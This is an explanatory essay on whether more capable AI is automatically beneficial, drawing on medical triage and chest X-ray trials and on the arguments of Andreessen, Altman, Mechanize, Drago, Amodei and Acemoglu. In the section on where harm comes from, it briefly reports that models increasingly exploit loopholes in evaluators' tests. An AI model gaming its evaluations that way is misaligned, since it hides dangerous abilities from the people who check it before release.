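# Whether More Capable AI Is Automatically Beneficial, and What Makes AI Tools Harmful

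## What capability and benefit mean, and the steps between them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that perform tasks such as reading, writing, planning and recognising images, which until recently only people could do well. Developers release stronger systems every few months, and people disagree about whether society will benefit. Some expect it to benefit more or less automatically. Others expect it to benefit only under conditions that a stronger system does not itself provide, such as well-run hospitals, sensible employers or effective laws. People on both sides often fail to distinguish how much a system can do from whether using it leaves anyone better off. A system can become much more capable without improving the lives of the people it serves.

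AI systems in December 2026 can do far more than the chatbots of 2023, which mostly answered typed questions. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes models that take in images and other data as well as text, and agents, which plan and carry out multi-step tasks, use software tools and need little human help. Some match or exceed human baselines on particular types of task, and results in software engineering keep improving. Developers also connect such models to robots, vehicles and industrial equipment. In February, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported gold-medal performance on the questions of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. It also reported that coding agents reliably finished some jobs that take a programmer half an hour.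 The leading systems have since well surpassed both results.

### The terms

Capability is what a system can do at its best on a defined task, and researchers usually measure it with a test. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at a given time. The World Internet Conference sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power for frontier models, so a model at the frontier one year may be ordinary the next.

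Reliability is how consistently a system does the task correctly across repeated runs and changed conditions. A model that solves a problem on one try in three has shown it is capable of solving it, but it isn't reliable. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) divides reliability into four parts, taken from fields of engineering where failures can kill. Consistency is whether the system behaves the same way when run again under identical conditions. Robustness is whether its performance declines gently or collapses when conditions change. Predictability is whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail, and safety is how bad the failures are. The paper treats all four as independent of raw capability, so evaluators have to measure them separately.

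Deployment means putting a system to use with real people, for a purpose someone has chosen. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms and institutions, including the changes they make to use it. Welfare is how well off people are, and it can rise or fall independently of measured output. A clinic that sees more patients in a day has raised its output, but the effect on its patients' welfare depends on what happens to them afterwards.

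### From a test score to better health

Several steps can separate an AI model's capability from people's welfare, as medical referrals show. When a general practitioner suspects a serious problem and writes to a hospital specialist, someone at the hospital reads the letter and decides how long the patient can safely wait. Doctors call this triage. Suppose an AI model reads the letters instead. Before anyone's health improves, the model has to score well on a test, its makers have to turn it into a dependable product, hospitals have to adopt it, their practice has to change as a result, and the change has to benefit patients.

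*Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals* (Roberts, 2026) tested 23 language models on 20 invented letters about joint and autoimmune disease. Each model sorted every letter three times into one of five categories, from "see within a day" to "see within twelve months". Four specialists sorted the same letters and then agreed on a reference answer for each, which the best models matched in 18 of the 20 cases. Larger models did better than smaller ones when the instruction was short, but this advantage disappeared when the instruction spelled out the triage rules and gave examples. Roberts suggests that large models can supply the unstated rules, while small models have to be given them.

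At this stage, the score may not reflect the skill. With 20 letters, a single case moves the result by five percentage points. The reference answers are also uncertain, since the four specialists chose the same category in only half the cases, and for eight letters Roberts accepted either of two neighbouring categories. Real letters are also messier than invented ones. Still, human triage is only moderately consistent, and a model that comes this close to a panel of specialists has an ability worth having.

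Good average performance is not enough to make a product dependable. Some of the otherwise strong models in the test put patients in too slow a category, even with the detailed instruction. A hospital can tolerate a tool that is too cautious, but if a tool occasionally sends an urgent case to the back of the queue, a patient may lose their sight. Roberts therefore recommends making any deployed system err toward urgency, with clinicians reviewing the most urgent categories and continuous audits for cases rated too low. The audits matter most, because a review of the letters marked urgent would miss those the model had wrongly marked routine.

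Few referral tools in published research have passed this stage. *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis* (Lim Fung, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) examined ten studies published up to February 2024, before most of today's models existed. Only two studies tested their software on new referrals as they arrived, and none checked whether it served some groups of patients worse. One tool was in daily use at a Chilean hospital, where over seven months it found 87 referrals, out of 4,472, that people had mislabelled.

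Hospitals then have to buy the product and connect it to their own systems. This stage is best documented for software that reads medical scans. In 2023 NHS England, the body that runs England's public health service, put £21 million into AI tools for chest scans at 66 hospital trusts and expected them to go live from December of that year. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, found that the first sites started in May 2024. The tools were running at 24 trusts by that November and at 43 by June 2025. The rollout was slow because IT systems and approval procedures differed from trust to trust, losing bidders challenged the contracts, and clinicians with full workloads had little time to take part. *Lessons learned from a multi-centre implementation of an artificial intelligence algorithm* reports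 similar delays with software that looks for spinal fractures. Five NHS hospitals needed between 5 and 13 months after signing the contract to satisfy the rules on handling patient data. One hospital withdrew, and the others needed another 7 to 12 months to analyse a first scan. A more capable algorithm would probably have shortened few of these delays.

Even after installing a tool, a hospital may go on working much as before. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in five English trusts, covering 93,326 chest X-rays requested by general practitioners. On randomly chosen days, the software moved suspicious images up the queue for reporting. The median wait for a report was 34 hours with prioritisation and 47 without it, but the median wait for a CT scan, the more detailed image that usually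 comes next, was 53 days either way. Patients with lung cancer waited a median of 44 days for their diagnosis with prioritisation and 46 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

"The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next," Nick Woznitza, the trial's principal investigator, told UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the work. National guidance asks for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but only 477 of the 13,347 scans in the trial came that soon. In an earlier study by members of the same team, a radiographer read each X-ray at once and sent suspicious cases for a CT scan the same day. This change cut the median time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32, a reduction that faster sorting alone did not achieve in the trial.

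Practice does sometimes change. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested a chatbot that interviews patients and writes a referral report before they see a specialist. Among 2,069 participants at two hospitals in western China, the average consultation fell from 4.41 minutes to 3.14 when patients used the chatbot on their own. Specialists in the trial saw about 28 patients a shift, compared with 25 for similar colleagues outside it. They also rated the chatbot's reports far above the ordinary ones, but the ordinary ones gave only the patient's age and sex. The main outcomes were time, coordination and ease of communication, so they don't show whether patients became healthier.

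In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI tool improved patients' health. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in Kenya, practitioners with a three-year diploma who provide much of the country's basic care, to work with or without a language model that reviewed their notes and raised alerts. Expert reviewers judged the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI group better. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the AI, but the margin of error ranged from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher.

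A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is quite possible and could be worth the money. The model cost about four cents a patient, and the central estimate is five fewer failures per thousand patients, so if the effect is real, avoiding each failure cost roughly $8 in model fees. Clinicians' habits may explain part of the weak result. Reviewers examined 1,000 cases in which the model had raised its most serious alert, and they rated its advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 195.

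### Where harm comes from

In these cases, the worst that usually happened was that people didn't benefit. AI tools can also leave people worse off than without them, because of faulty data, unreliable or reckless behavior, misuse, or a bad purpose.

Faulty data does harm because a model learns the mistakes in its training data. Before their trial, Tao and colleagues compared their chatbot with a version of the same model further trained on conversations from local clinics. The further-trained version did worse at clinical decisions. They warn that such conversations may contain diagnostic shortcuts and social biases, which a model can then repeat with every patient.

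Unreliable conduct includes simple errors, such as a triage model marking an urgent letter as routine. Reckless conduct is pursuing a task by means nobody wanted. In a mild example from Bengio and colleagues, models have been exploiting loopholes in evaluators' tests more often, which makes dangerous abilities easier to miss before release.

Misuse means using a system in a way that breaks the developer's rules or the law, while intending harm or disregarding it. A common example is fraudsters generating the text and pictures for a scam.

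People can use AI for a harmful purpose without breaking the law. In the referral test, the detailed instruction was to make patients wait as long as they safely could and to "be ruthless in completely ignoring pain severity". Where specialists are scarce, that rule can be defended because it keeps the early appointments for people who might otherwise die or lose an organ. But an insurer could apply the same rule when specialists have plenty of free appointments, just to put off paying for treatment. The model would sort every letter exactly as instructed, and patients would spend months in pain that a doctor could have relieved.

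Faulty data and unreliable behavior are failures of the tool, so a better tool could in principle reduce both. Misuse and bad purposes can cause harm even when the tool works perfectly. The fraudster and the insurer want the same accuracy as an honest hospital, and a more capable model may serve them better too.

### Three meanings of "automatically beneficial"

Misuse is enough to refute the claim that more capable AI is automatically beneficial, if the claim means that every gain in capability helps. A model that writes more convincing fraudulent messages is more capable, but that doesn't benefit the people it is used to defraud.

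A more modest claim is that gains in capability help on balance, without special effort. Some advances do harm and others have no effect, but ordinary motives, such as a firm's wish for customers or a hospital's wish for shorter queues, lead people to put enough of them to good use that the overall effect is positive. The referral test gives this claim a little support, because the larger models needed less instruction to do well. Greater capability can therefore reduce the work users must do to make a tool useful.

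The third possible meaning is that gains in capability help if institutions make the changes needed to benefit from them. According to UCLH, Woznitza and colleagues argued after the X-ray trial for a redesigned service in which a suspicious image triggers the CT booking, clinical review and referral before the patient leaves the department. That takes staff and money as well as software. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) argues more generally that capability makes productivity gains possible but does not guarantee them, and that productivity gains can fail to improve welfare. The argument is conceptual, and Herrera does not test it on data.

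In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) call capability a poor proxy for human impact. They tested how ten frontier models treated users in 48,540 simulated conversations and had another model judge the transcripts. The models showed the desirable behaviour, such as guiding a student's reasoning, in 68.7 per cent of the evaluations that looked for one, but avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1 per cent of those that looked for harm. Because the users were simulated, these figures measure the models' behaviour but not its effect on people's welfare.

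Whether gains in capability help "on balance" or only "if institutions do their part" depends on what counts as special effort. If hospitals rearrange their cancer services in the normal course of business once AI makes reading scans cheap, the benefit required no special effort, but if a government has to fund or order the change, the benefit was conditional. Four views shape the debate, and they differ mainly on this point. One is that more capable AI is good by default and ordinary adaptation will do the rest. Each of the other three adds a requirement that ordinary adaptation may not meet: a deliberate effort to build tools that make workers more valuable, good choices about deployment, or protection against dangers that capability itself adds.

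## The view that more capable AI is good by default

The best-known defenders of this view build AI or invest in it. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, set it out in "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay his firm, a16z, published in June 2023. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, gave a more cautious version two years later in "The Gentle Singularity". The most radical version is "The future of AI is already written" (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025), an essay for Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate the whole economy. All of them profit if the public agrees, so their arguments need checking, but this doesn't make them wrong.

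The case has three premises. Intelligence helps produce nearly everything people want, so more of it should speed up medicine, science and economic growth. Earlier technologies raised living standards even though they destroyed jobs. And each year of delay means deaths that faster progress would have prevented.

### Intelligence as an input

Andreessen begins with the finding from psychology that more intelligent people tend to do better at school and at work, earn more, stay healthier and live longer. He also credits human intelligence with lifting humanity out of subsistence farming. He expects AI to improve all these outcomes further by adding to the intelligence that everyone can draw on. Prakash (2023) quotes one of his examples, a tutor for every child that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate, infinitely knowledgeable, infinitely helpful".

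Altman relies more on science, which he considers the main source of progress. He says the scarcest inputs to progress have long been ideas and the energy to carry them out, and he expects both to become abundant soon. He reports that scientists already say they are two or three times more productive with AI. Researchers can also use AI to improve AI, and if they could do a decade of research in a year, everything that depends on research would speed up. The "singularity" of his title is the point at which AI progress runs away. According to Fortune (2026), the futurist Ray Kurzweil helped to popularise the word with a 2005 book that predicted human-level AI around 2029. Altman expects the singularity to feel gentle because people will get used to each advance before the next.

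Much of this is hard to dispute. New antibiotics and better batteries start with someone working something out, and if machines can do that too, there should be more of both. But Andreessen's evidence compares people with one another, and part of what more intelligent people gain is an advantage over other people. AI tutors could teach every child more, but not every child can get an above-average job. People also use their intelligence mostly for their own ends, whereas an AI model works towards whatever goal its owner sets. If an insurer uses a model to delay a patient's treatment, for example, the patient gains nothing from the model's intelligence.

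Andreessen agrees that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, and his remedy is to enforce existing laws and use AI for defence. Altman sets larger conditions. He thinks abundant intelligence and energy could bring almost anything else, but he adds "good governance" in brackets. He also wants developers to solve the alignment problem first, which means ensuring that AI systems reliably pursue what people collectively want in the long run. His example of failure is the social media feed, a capable system that does harm because it is very good at keeping people scrolling, against what they would want on reflection. His position is therefore closer to "good if developers and governments do their part" than his tone suggests. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, still accuses him of reassuring readers when the default is for things to go badly.

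### Jobs and living standards

Andreessen thinks people who fear mass unemployment wrongly assume that there is a fixed amount of work to do, which economists call the lump of labour fallacy. When a machine makes a product cheaper, buyers spend the money they save on other things, including new products, and the firms that make those things hire the displaced workers. Workers with better tools also produce more, so employers compete for them and wages rise. Andreessen points out that in late 2019, after a decade of worry about outsourcing and another about automation, the world had more jobs at higher wages than ever before.

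He thinks the same would happen even if machines took over every existing job. Prices would fall almost to nothing and new industries would appear. If AI took those jobs too, the cycle would repeat. He expects the gains to spread because sellers want the largest possible market. Tesla began with an expensive sports car and then made cheaper models, and in 2023 anyone could already use some of the best chatbots for free. He blames today's inequality on housing, education and health care, where he thinks governments have done most to keep technology out. The English X-ray trial only partly fits that explanation, because a public health service did adopt the software and patients still waited just as long for their next scan.

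History supports Andreessen's argument where machines take over some tasks and leave others to people. Weavers' children could become clerks because no loom could do a clerk's work. His argument is weaker for full automation, because firms in the new industries would hire people only where they were still better or cheaper than machines. Altman thinks some such work will remain, because people care about other people and not much about machines.

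Matthew Barnett of Mechanize has doubted that wages would hold up. *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago's reply to Mechanize, quotes an earlier article in which Barnett considers AI that can replace people at every task, including tasks nobody has invented yet. Firms could multiply such AI workers quickly, but not land or natural sources of energy. As more workers shared the same land and energy, each additional one would add less output, and wages could fall to the cost of running an AI system, which might be less than a human needs to stay alive. Barnett put the chance of wages falling that far at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

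People might still live well without wages. Drago reports that Mechanize expects them to live on government support, investments or charity, because rich countries already redistribute income on a huge scale. He doubts that a state would stay generous to citizens whose work it no longer needed. In many oil states, the rulers live off the oil and invest little in the population, though Mechanize can cite Qatar as a better example. Barnett himself has conceded that people could lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution. Andreessen's point about sellers doesn't remove this worry, since firms have no reason to sell to people who have no income.

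### The cost of delay

If AI will cure diseases, delaying it means that some people will die who could have been saved. Andreessen calls developing AI a moral obligation, and Barnett and colleagues want to speed up automation partly because new cures could lengthen the lives of billions of people alive today. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives an example in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 won approval in nine months, far faster than usual, but Amodei thinks two months would arguably have been enough. If he is right, earlier approval could have saved some of the people who died in the other seven months.

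If AI-designed cures would save ten million lives a year from the day they arrive, postponing them by a year would lose ten million lives. But suppose the extra year also lowered the risk of a disaster that would kill all eight billion people. If the risk fell by more than an eighth of a percentage point, the delay would save more lives on average than it lost. Whether to delay therefore depends on how large the risk is and how much a delay would reduce it. On these grounds, someone who thinks such a disaster impossible should oppose any delay, but someone who puts the risk at several per cent, and thinks a year of safety work would noticeably reduce it, should accept quite a long one.

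The argument also assumes that getting AI a year sooner means getting cures a year sooner. In the X-ray trial, faster reports did little or nothing to speed up diagnosis. When something other than AI is delaying the benefit, getting AI sooner saves few lives.

### The argument that full automation is inevitable

Barnett and colleagues reject the common belief that society can choose between AI agents that take over whole jobs and AI tools that help workers do them. They compare humanity to a stream that will reach the bottom of a valley even if people put barriers in its way.

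Their first evidence is that inventors often make the same invention at the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. If inventions appear as soon as earlier ones make them possible, no single inventor's decision matters much. Barnett and colleagues see the same pattern in AI. They calculate that the computing power needed for a model like OpenAI's GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

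Isolated societies also develop similar technologies and institutions. When Hernán Cortés arrived in 1519, the Aztecs had developed apart from Europe for more than 10,000 years, yet they too had irrigated fields, cities laid out on a grid, currency, tax officials and a professional army. Barnett and colleagues infer that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which different societies will find independently.

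Barnett and colleagues then argue that people can give up a technology only if they have a good substitute. Countries could do without nuclear power because they had coal, oil and gas. Nothing could replace nuclear weapons, and many countries built them despite international efforts to limit their spread. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but the effort collapsed within five years. Human cloning has been feasible for about a generation, and nobody has developed it. Barnett and colleagues respond to this apparent exception by arguing that cloning would take decades or even centuries to give anyone a meaningful advantage, so we can infer little from its absence about technologies with immediate benefits.

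The essay argues that AI brings immediate benefits in almost every industry, and it predicts that any country that refuses AI will fall far behind. It also argues that tools for workers would not be enough. A better vacuum still needs a cleaner in the room, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. The same reasoning applies to virtually every job, so the essay concludes that full automation is inevitable. The essay, which ends with a job advertisement for software engineers, adds that full automation will be good because it will bring vast wealth, longer lives and perhaps an end to chronic pain.

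### Drago's reply

Drago is also an interested party because he co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that serve individual users. He named his reply after John Calvin, the theologian who taught that God decides before people are born whether to save them.

Drago first disputes the history. The peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on children's toys but didn't use them for transport, even though the Maya built a nearly straight road more than sixty miles long. Greek craftsmen made a mechanical computer for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody built anything comparably complex until at least the fourteenth century. Societies can evidently leave a useful idea unused for a very long time. Barnett and colleagues could reply that Mexico did eventually adopt the wheel. Drago objects that no evidence could count against such a claim, because any technology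 a society did without can be dismissed as not decisive, and any that arrived centuries late can still be called inevitable.

Drago's best example is renewable energy. It used to cost more than fossil fuels, but it became competitive after governments subsidised it and investors backed it because people wanted to limit climate change. Drago wants developers to do the same for AI that makes people more useful. The example shows that people can create a substitute on purpose, but it doesn't refute the claim about substitutes, since Barnett and colleagues themselves used energy to illustrate it. The dispute depends on whether AI that helps workers can keep up with AI that replaces them. Drago thinks it might, because it would have more customers and its makers would learn from them faster, but he admits he can't guarantee it. He also counted on tools for workers being more useful than autonomous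 agents, as they were in 2025. That lead looks smaller now. In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that models were producing most of the code at major AI companies.

Drago is less convincing when he asks why Mechanize needs to recruit anyone if its goal is inevitable. People can sensibly try to hurry something that will happen anyway.

### From "inevitable" to "good"

Even if automation is inevitable, hurrying it needs a justification, because an outcome can be both certain and bad. If automation is coming anyway, so are the cures it would bring, and Mechanize can only bring them sooner. Its moral case therefore rests on the harm of delay, and it has to show that the years saved are worth more than what people could have done with that time. Barnett and colleagues think the benefits will probably far exceed the downsides, but they don't estimate the downsides. If Barnett's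 odds on wages are anywhere near right, governments could have less than 20 years to find another way for people to live, and hurrying would shorten that.

Barnett and colleagues also concede that governments may manage to delay a technology or regulate its use, even if they can't prevent it. Most of what matters to the people living through the change could therefore still vary, including whether machines replace most workers in 2035 or in 2060, whether a few companies or millions of people own the machines, and whether adequate public support exists by then. Drago adds that people remain responsible for what they choose to build, whatever their incentives.

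### Amodei's conditional version

Amodei shares much of the optimism. He thinks many of AI's benefits will come almost inevitably unless the risks prevent them, and *Machines of Loving Grace* sketches what happens if all goes well. He imagines AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times faster than a person and runs as millions of copies. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and most of the essay is about how much it could get done in five to ten years.

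To work this out he borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and if it has run out of planes, another pilot adds nothing. Economists would say that the marginal return to pilots, meaning what one more would contribute, is zero. Amodei wants people to think about intelligence in the same way, and to ask how much being smarter would help with a given task and how soon. He lists five things that can hold progress back when intelligence is plentiful:

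- The physical world is slow. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and one experiment often has to wait for the result of another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have many ingenious theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- Laws, habits and governments limit what anyone can do, sometimes for good reason.
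- The laws of physics set absolute limits.

Intelligence can eventually get around some of these obstacles, for instance by devising a laboratory test that replaces an animal experiment. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) has since formalized the idea in a model where each further proportional gain in machine intelligence speeds up research less than the last.

Amodei thinks the return to intelligence is high in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in the field. These discoveries are often new tools, such as gene editing or a better microscope. He argues that talent limits them more than money does, because the same few researchers tend to make them, often on small projects that nobody expected much from. The discoveries also tend to come later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR,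 part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI systems could work on them in parallel.

He therefore guesses that powerful AI could make such discoveries at least ten times faster and fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could fit a century into one year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time. He hopes the results will include treatments for nearly all natural infectious diseases, a fall of 95 per cent or more in cancer deaths, and a human lifespan of about 150 years.

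Amodei stresses that these are guesses. If the big discoveries depend more on luck or slow experiments than he believes, a tenfold speed-up is too much to expect. If AI keeps improving far beyond the best human scientists and builds its own laboratories, tenfold may be too low. He also worries little about delivery, reasoning that effective drugs generally reach patients. AI tools may reach patients less reliably than drugs do, since many NHS hospitals still lacked their new chest-scan software more than a year after the planned start.

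Amodei is more doubtful about AI's benefits outside medicine. He can imagine poor countries' economies growing by 20 per cent a year, but calls this "a dream scenario, not what happens by default". He sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour peace or democracy, since it can help both sides in a conflict and makes propaganda and surveillance easier. He thinks the hardest question is how people will find meaning and earn a living when AI does everything.

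### Drug approval and sharing the gains

By June 2026 Amodei was asking governments to act. In 2024 he thought clinical trials might hold up a very effective new drug for only about a year, because regulators approve such drugs more quickly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he still expects better drugs to move faster, but he points out that a typical candidate takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European system. Regulators designed these systems on the assumption that many candidates don't work or aren't safe. AI could send them far more candidates, which, he writes, "will simply jam or overload this system" without reform.

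Amodei wants regulators to decide now what proof they would need before accepting an AI prediction of toxicity in place of tests on several animal species. They could also plan for trials that recruit fewer volunteers and compare the treated patients with a group constructed from data. These reforms matter to the argument about delay because a cure that AI finds a year earlier reaches patients no sooner if it then waits an extra year for approval. Andreessen would probably agree about approval delays, since he blames government for much of the slow progress in health care. But Amodei wants lighter rules only for what AI helps to produce, and he calls for mandatory testing of the most powerful AI models.

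Andreessen and Amodei disagree more sharply about who will benefit. Andreessen trusts competition to spread the gains. Amodei warns that the economy could get stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting", where AI does most mental work better than people and the economy grows easily, but many people see little of the gain. He regards lasting job loss as undesirable and dangerous. He would first try to slow it with wage insurance, which would make up the difference when someone had to take a lower-paid job, and with tax incentives for employers to avoid layoffs. If the demand for workers fell permanently, he would want governments to support a large share of the workforce, perhaps through a universal basic income funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. He accepts that such policies would be costly and inefficient, but expects AI-driven growth to help pay for them.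 He is less sure that they will come in time, because Congress can take several years to pass a law, and he writes that AI can go from an amusing toy to his country of geniuses in that time.

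## The view that AI should be steered toward making workers more valuable

Three economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology want developers to build AI tools that make workers more valuable. Amodei's proposals, by contrast, would mostly help people after AI had taken their work or made it less valuable. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They accept that AI can automate a lot of work, and that automation often lowers prices. But they think AI could do just as much by collaborating with workers, and that companies have too little reason to build it that way.

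In this argument, expertise means the know-how that a particular task requires. Workers earn a good wage for it only if employers need it and few people have it. In the United States, an air traffic controller earns about $145,000 a year and a school crossing guard about $40,000. Both prevent collisions, but a crossing guard learns the job in one to three days, while a controller needs two to four years of classes and then thousands of hours of apprenticeship.

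### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues classify technologies by their effects on output, expertise and the labour share, which is the fraction of income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital.

| Kind of technology | Example | Output per hour | Value of expertise | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper in place of a manual one | Rises | May rise or fall | About the same |
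| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster electric stripper | Rises | May rise or fall | About the same |
| Automating | Robot that installs cable | Rises | Falls | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling | Sensor that reads blood oxygen | Rises | Rises for newcomers, may fall for incumbents | May rise or fall |
| New task-creating | Fibre-optic networks | Rises | Rises | Rises |

The first two kinds make people or machines better at tasks they already do. An electrician with an electric wire stripper finishes sooner, so each job costs less. Electricians then earn more if customers order much more wiring, but may earn less if customers order only a little more. Either way, people and machines keep the same tasks, so the labour share hardly changes. This holds only for narrow improvements. A technology that made machines better at every task would shift work towards them, much as automation does, and general-purpose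 AI may be closer to that kind of technology.

Automation takes tasks away from people. If a robot makes wiring cheaper, demand may rise sharply, but the robot does the extra work and the electrician's knowledge of cabling loses its value. Workers see the difference between a machine that saves them time and one that replaces what employers pay them for. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, but in 2023 they went on strike partly over AI.

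The theory behind the labour-share column comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), which concludes that automation always lowers the labour share, even when it raises productivity, and that new tasks always raise the labour share. Suppose an industry's income divides equally among ten tasks and workers perform seven of them, so they receive 70 per cent. If a machine takes over one task, their share falls to 60 per cent. If a new technology then adds two tasks that only people can do, workers perform eight of the twelve tasks and receive 67 per cent.

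New tasks also need new expertise. Fibre-optic cables and heating systems that detect who is in a room required electricians to learn things nobody had needed to know before. New jobs don't necessarily require new expertise. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, but most were low-paid warehousing and delivery jobs that people could learn quickly.

Expertise-levelling tools let more people do a task that already exists. Measuring a patient's blood oxygen once took someone to draw the blood, a laboratory technician to analyse it, and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. A medical technician can now do it with a small sensor. The sensor makes the medical technician more valuable, but may reduce the value of the people who did the task before. Only new tasks raise the value of some workers' expertise without lowering the value of anyone else's, so only they count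 as unambiguously pro-worker.

The economist Joshua Gans finds a contradiction here. If expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, then giving more people the same ability makes it less valuable. When few people could read and write, those who could did very well, and mass schooling ended their advantage. Under this scheme, schooling would be rated as mixed, like the oxygen sensor, yet nobody concludes that schooling is bad for workers.

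Gans is right that the "pro-worker" label is a poor guide to what is good for people. It covers only their interests as sellers of their skills, although workers are also patients who benefit from quicker tests. Acemoglu and colleagues could answer that calling a technology "ambiguous" doesn't mean opposing it. They even want to loosen the licensing rules that stop nurse practitioners from doing some of doctors' work. But that means they favour some levelling tools in practice, so being unambiguously pro-worker can't be their test of which tools deserve support.

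### Three tools for aircraft mechanics

The paper applies the scheme to three imaginary AI tools for aircraft mechanics. About 161,000 people in the United States did this job in 2024, at a median wage of $79,000. Certified mechanics must pass federal exams.

The Automator takes input from cameras, microphones and heat sensors on a hard hat and tells the wearer what to do. Anyone who can handle basic tools and follow directions could maintain an airliner with it. Airlines would have no reason to keep paying for training they no longer needed, so mechanics' pay would fall even if airlines hired more of them. The developers eventually aim to have robots do the manual work too.

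The Assistant needs a trained mechanic to send it readings, photographs and notes. It recommends tests and repairs, fills in the paperwork and generates practice cases. With its help, mechanics could fix rare faults that they couldn't fix before. Beginners could also do jobs that airlines used to reserve for experienced mechanics, who would face more competition. The Assistant therefore creates some new tasks and narrows some gaps in expertise, and Acemoglu and colleagues call it only "much closer" to pro-worker AI.

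Liftoff teaches aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, first in simulations and then with live support on the job. Spaceflight companies need this expertise and almost nobody has it yet, so the newcomers compete with no one. Liftoff is therefore the only clear success of the three, but that result depends on the paper's assumption that there are no incumbents. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that such tools may be rare. They also expect today's trainees to resent a Liftoff II that trains their competitors even faster.

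The paper's real examples are more modest. Engineers at the electrical company Schneider Electric reportedly write maintenance reports in half the time with an AI assistant, though there is no data on their wages. The evidence is better for a tool used by deaf and hard-of-hearing couriers in China, who often have to phone customers to get into locked buildings. In 2024 a delivery platform gave them a chatbot that turns their typed messages into speech and the customer's replies into text. Their customer reviews became as good as those of other couriers, and their overall performance became better, as their greater experience would predict. By the paper's own scheme, the chatbot looks like levelling, since it let more people do an existing task, and it was clearly good for the couriers.

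### Why an assistant can afford mistakes

If AI can act like an expert, a company might use it to replace the expert. Acemoglu and colleagues think this will usually fail, because a tool that works alone has to be right almost every time. People wouldn't accept a spreadsheet that made up figures. They also mention an AI-run vending machine that customers talked into giving away PlayStations and stocking live fish. A tool that helps an expert can be much less accurate and still be useful, just as a stethoscope helps a doctor make better diagnoses even though it is far from infallible.

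This argument depends on the expert noticing when the tool is wrong and following its advice when it is right. The paper cites research in which some combinations of people and AI did worse than people or AI alone. The clinicians in the Kenyan trial often didn't fully follow sound advice.

How reliable an automating tool must be also depends on how hard its work is to check. A mistake in an aircraft engine can kill people, while a programmer can test new software before anyone uses it. Automation has therefore moved quickly in programming. In February 2026 Acemoglu and colleagues wrote that AI was not ready to automate most expert work, and by June Amodei was reporting that models produced most of the code at major AI companies. As reliability improves, more jobs can be automated, so the case for assistants is strongest if progress is slow.

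Acemoglu expects slow progress. In a July 2026 essay, which the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) published in translation, he predicted that AI would be able to replace people completely in less than 5 per cent of work over the next ten years. His co-author Autor may be less sure. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, puts Acemoglu among "the patient" in its map of the debate about AI and jobs, but puts Autor among "the excited", alongside Andreessen.

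Acemoglu also doubts that automation raises productivity as much as people assume. He told Fortune (2026) that the gains are large only when machines are significantly cheaper or better than people at the task. Economists call automation with small gains "so-so automation." In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) imagines that the mythical inventor Daedalus had automated every job in Greece 3,500 years ago. The Greeks would have had all the pots, tunics and incense they wanted without working, but nothing like modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services. The example is a good argument against machines that only repeat existing tasks, but an AI that automated Daedalus's own job could invent new goods too.

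### The historical record

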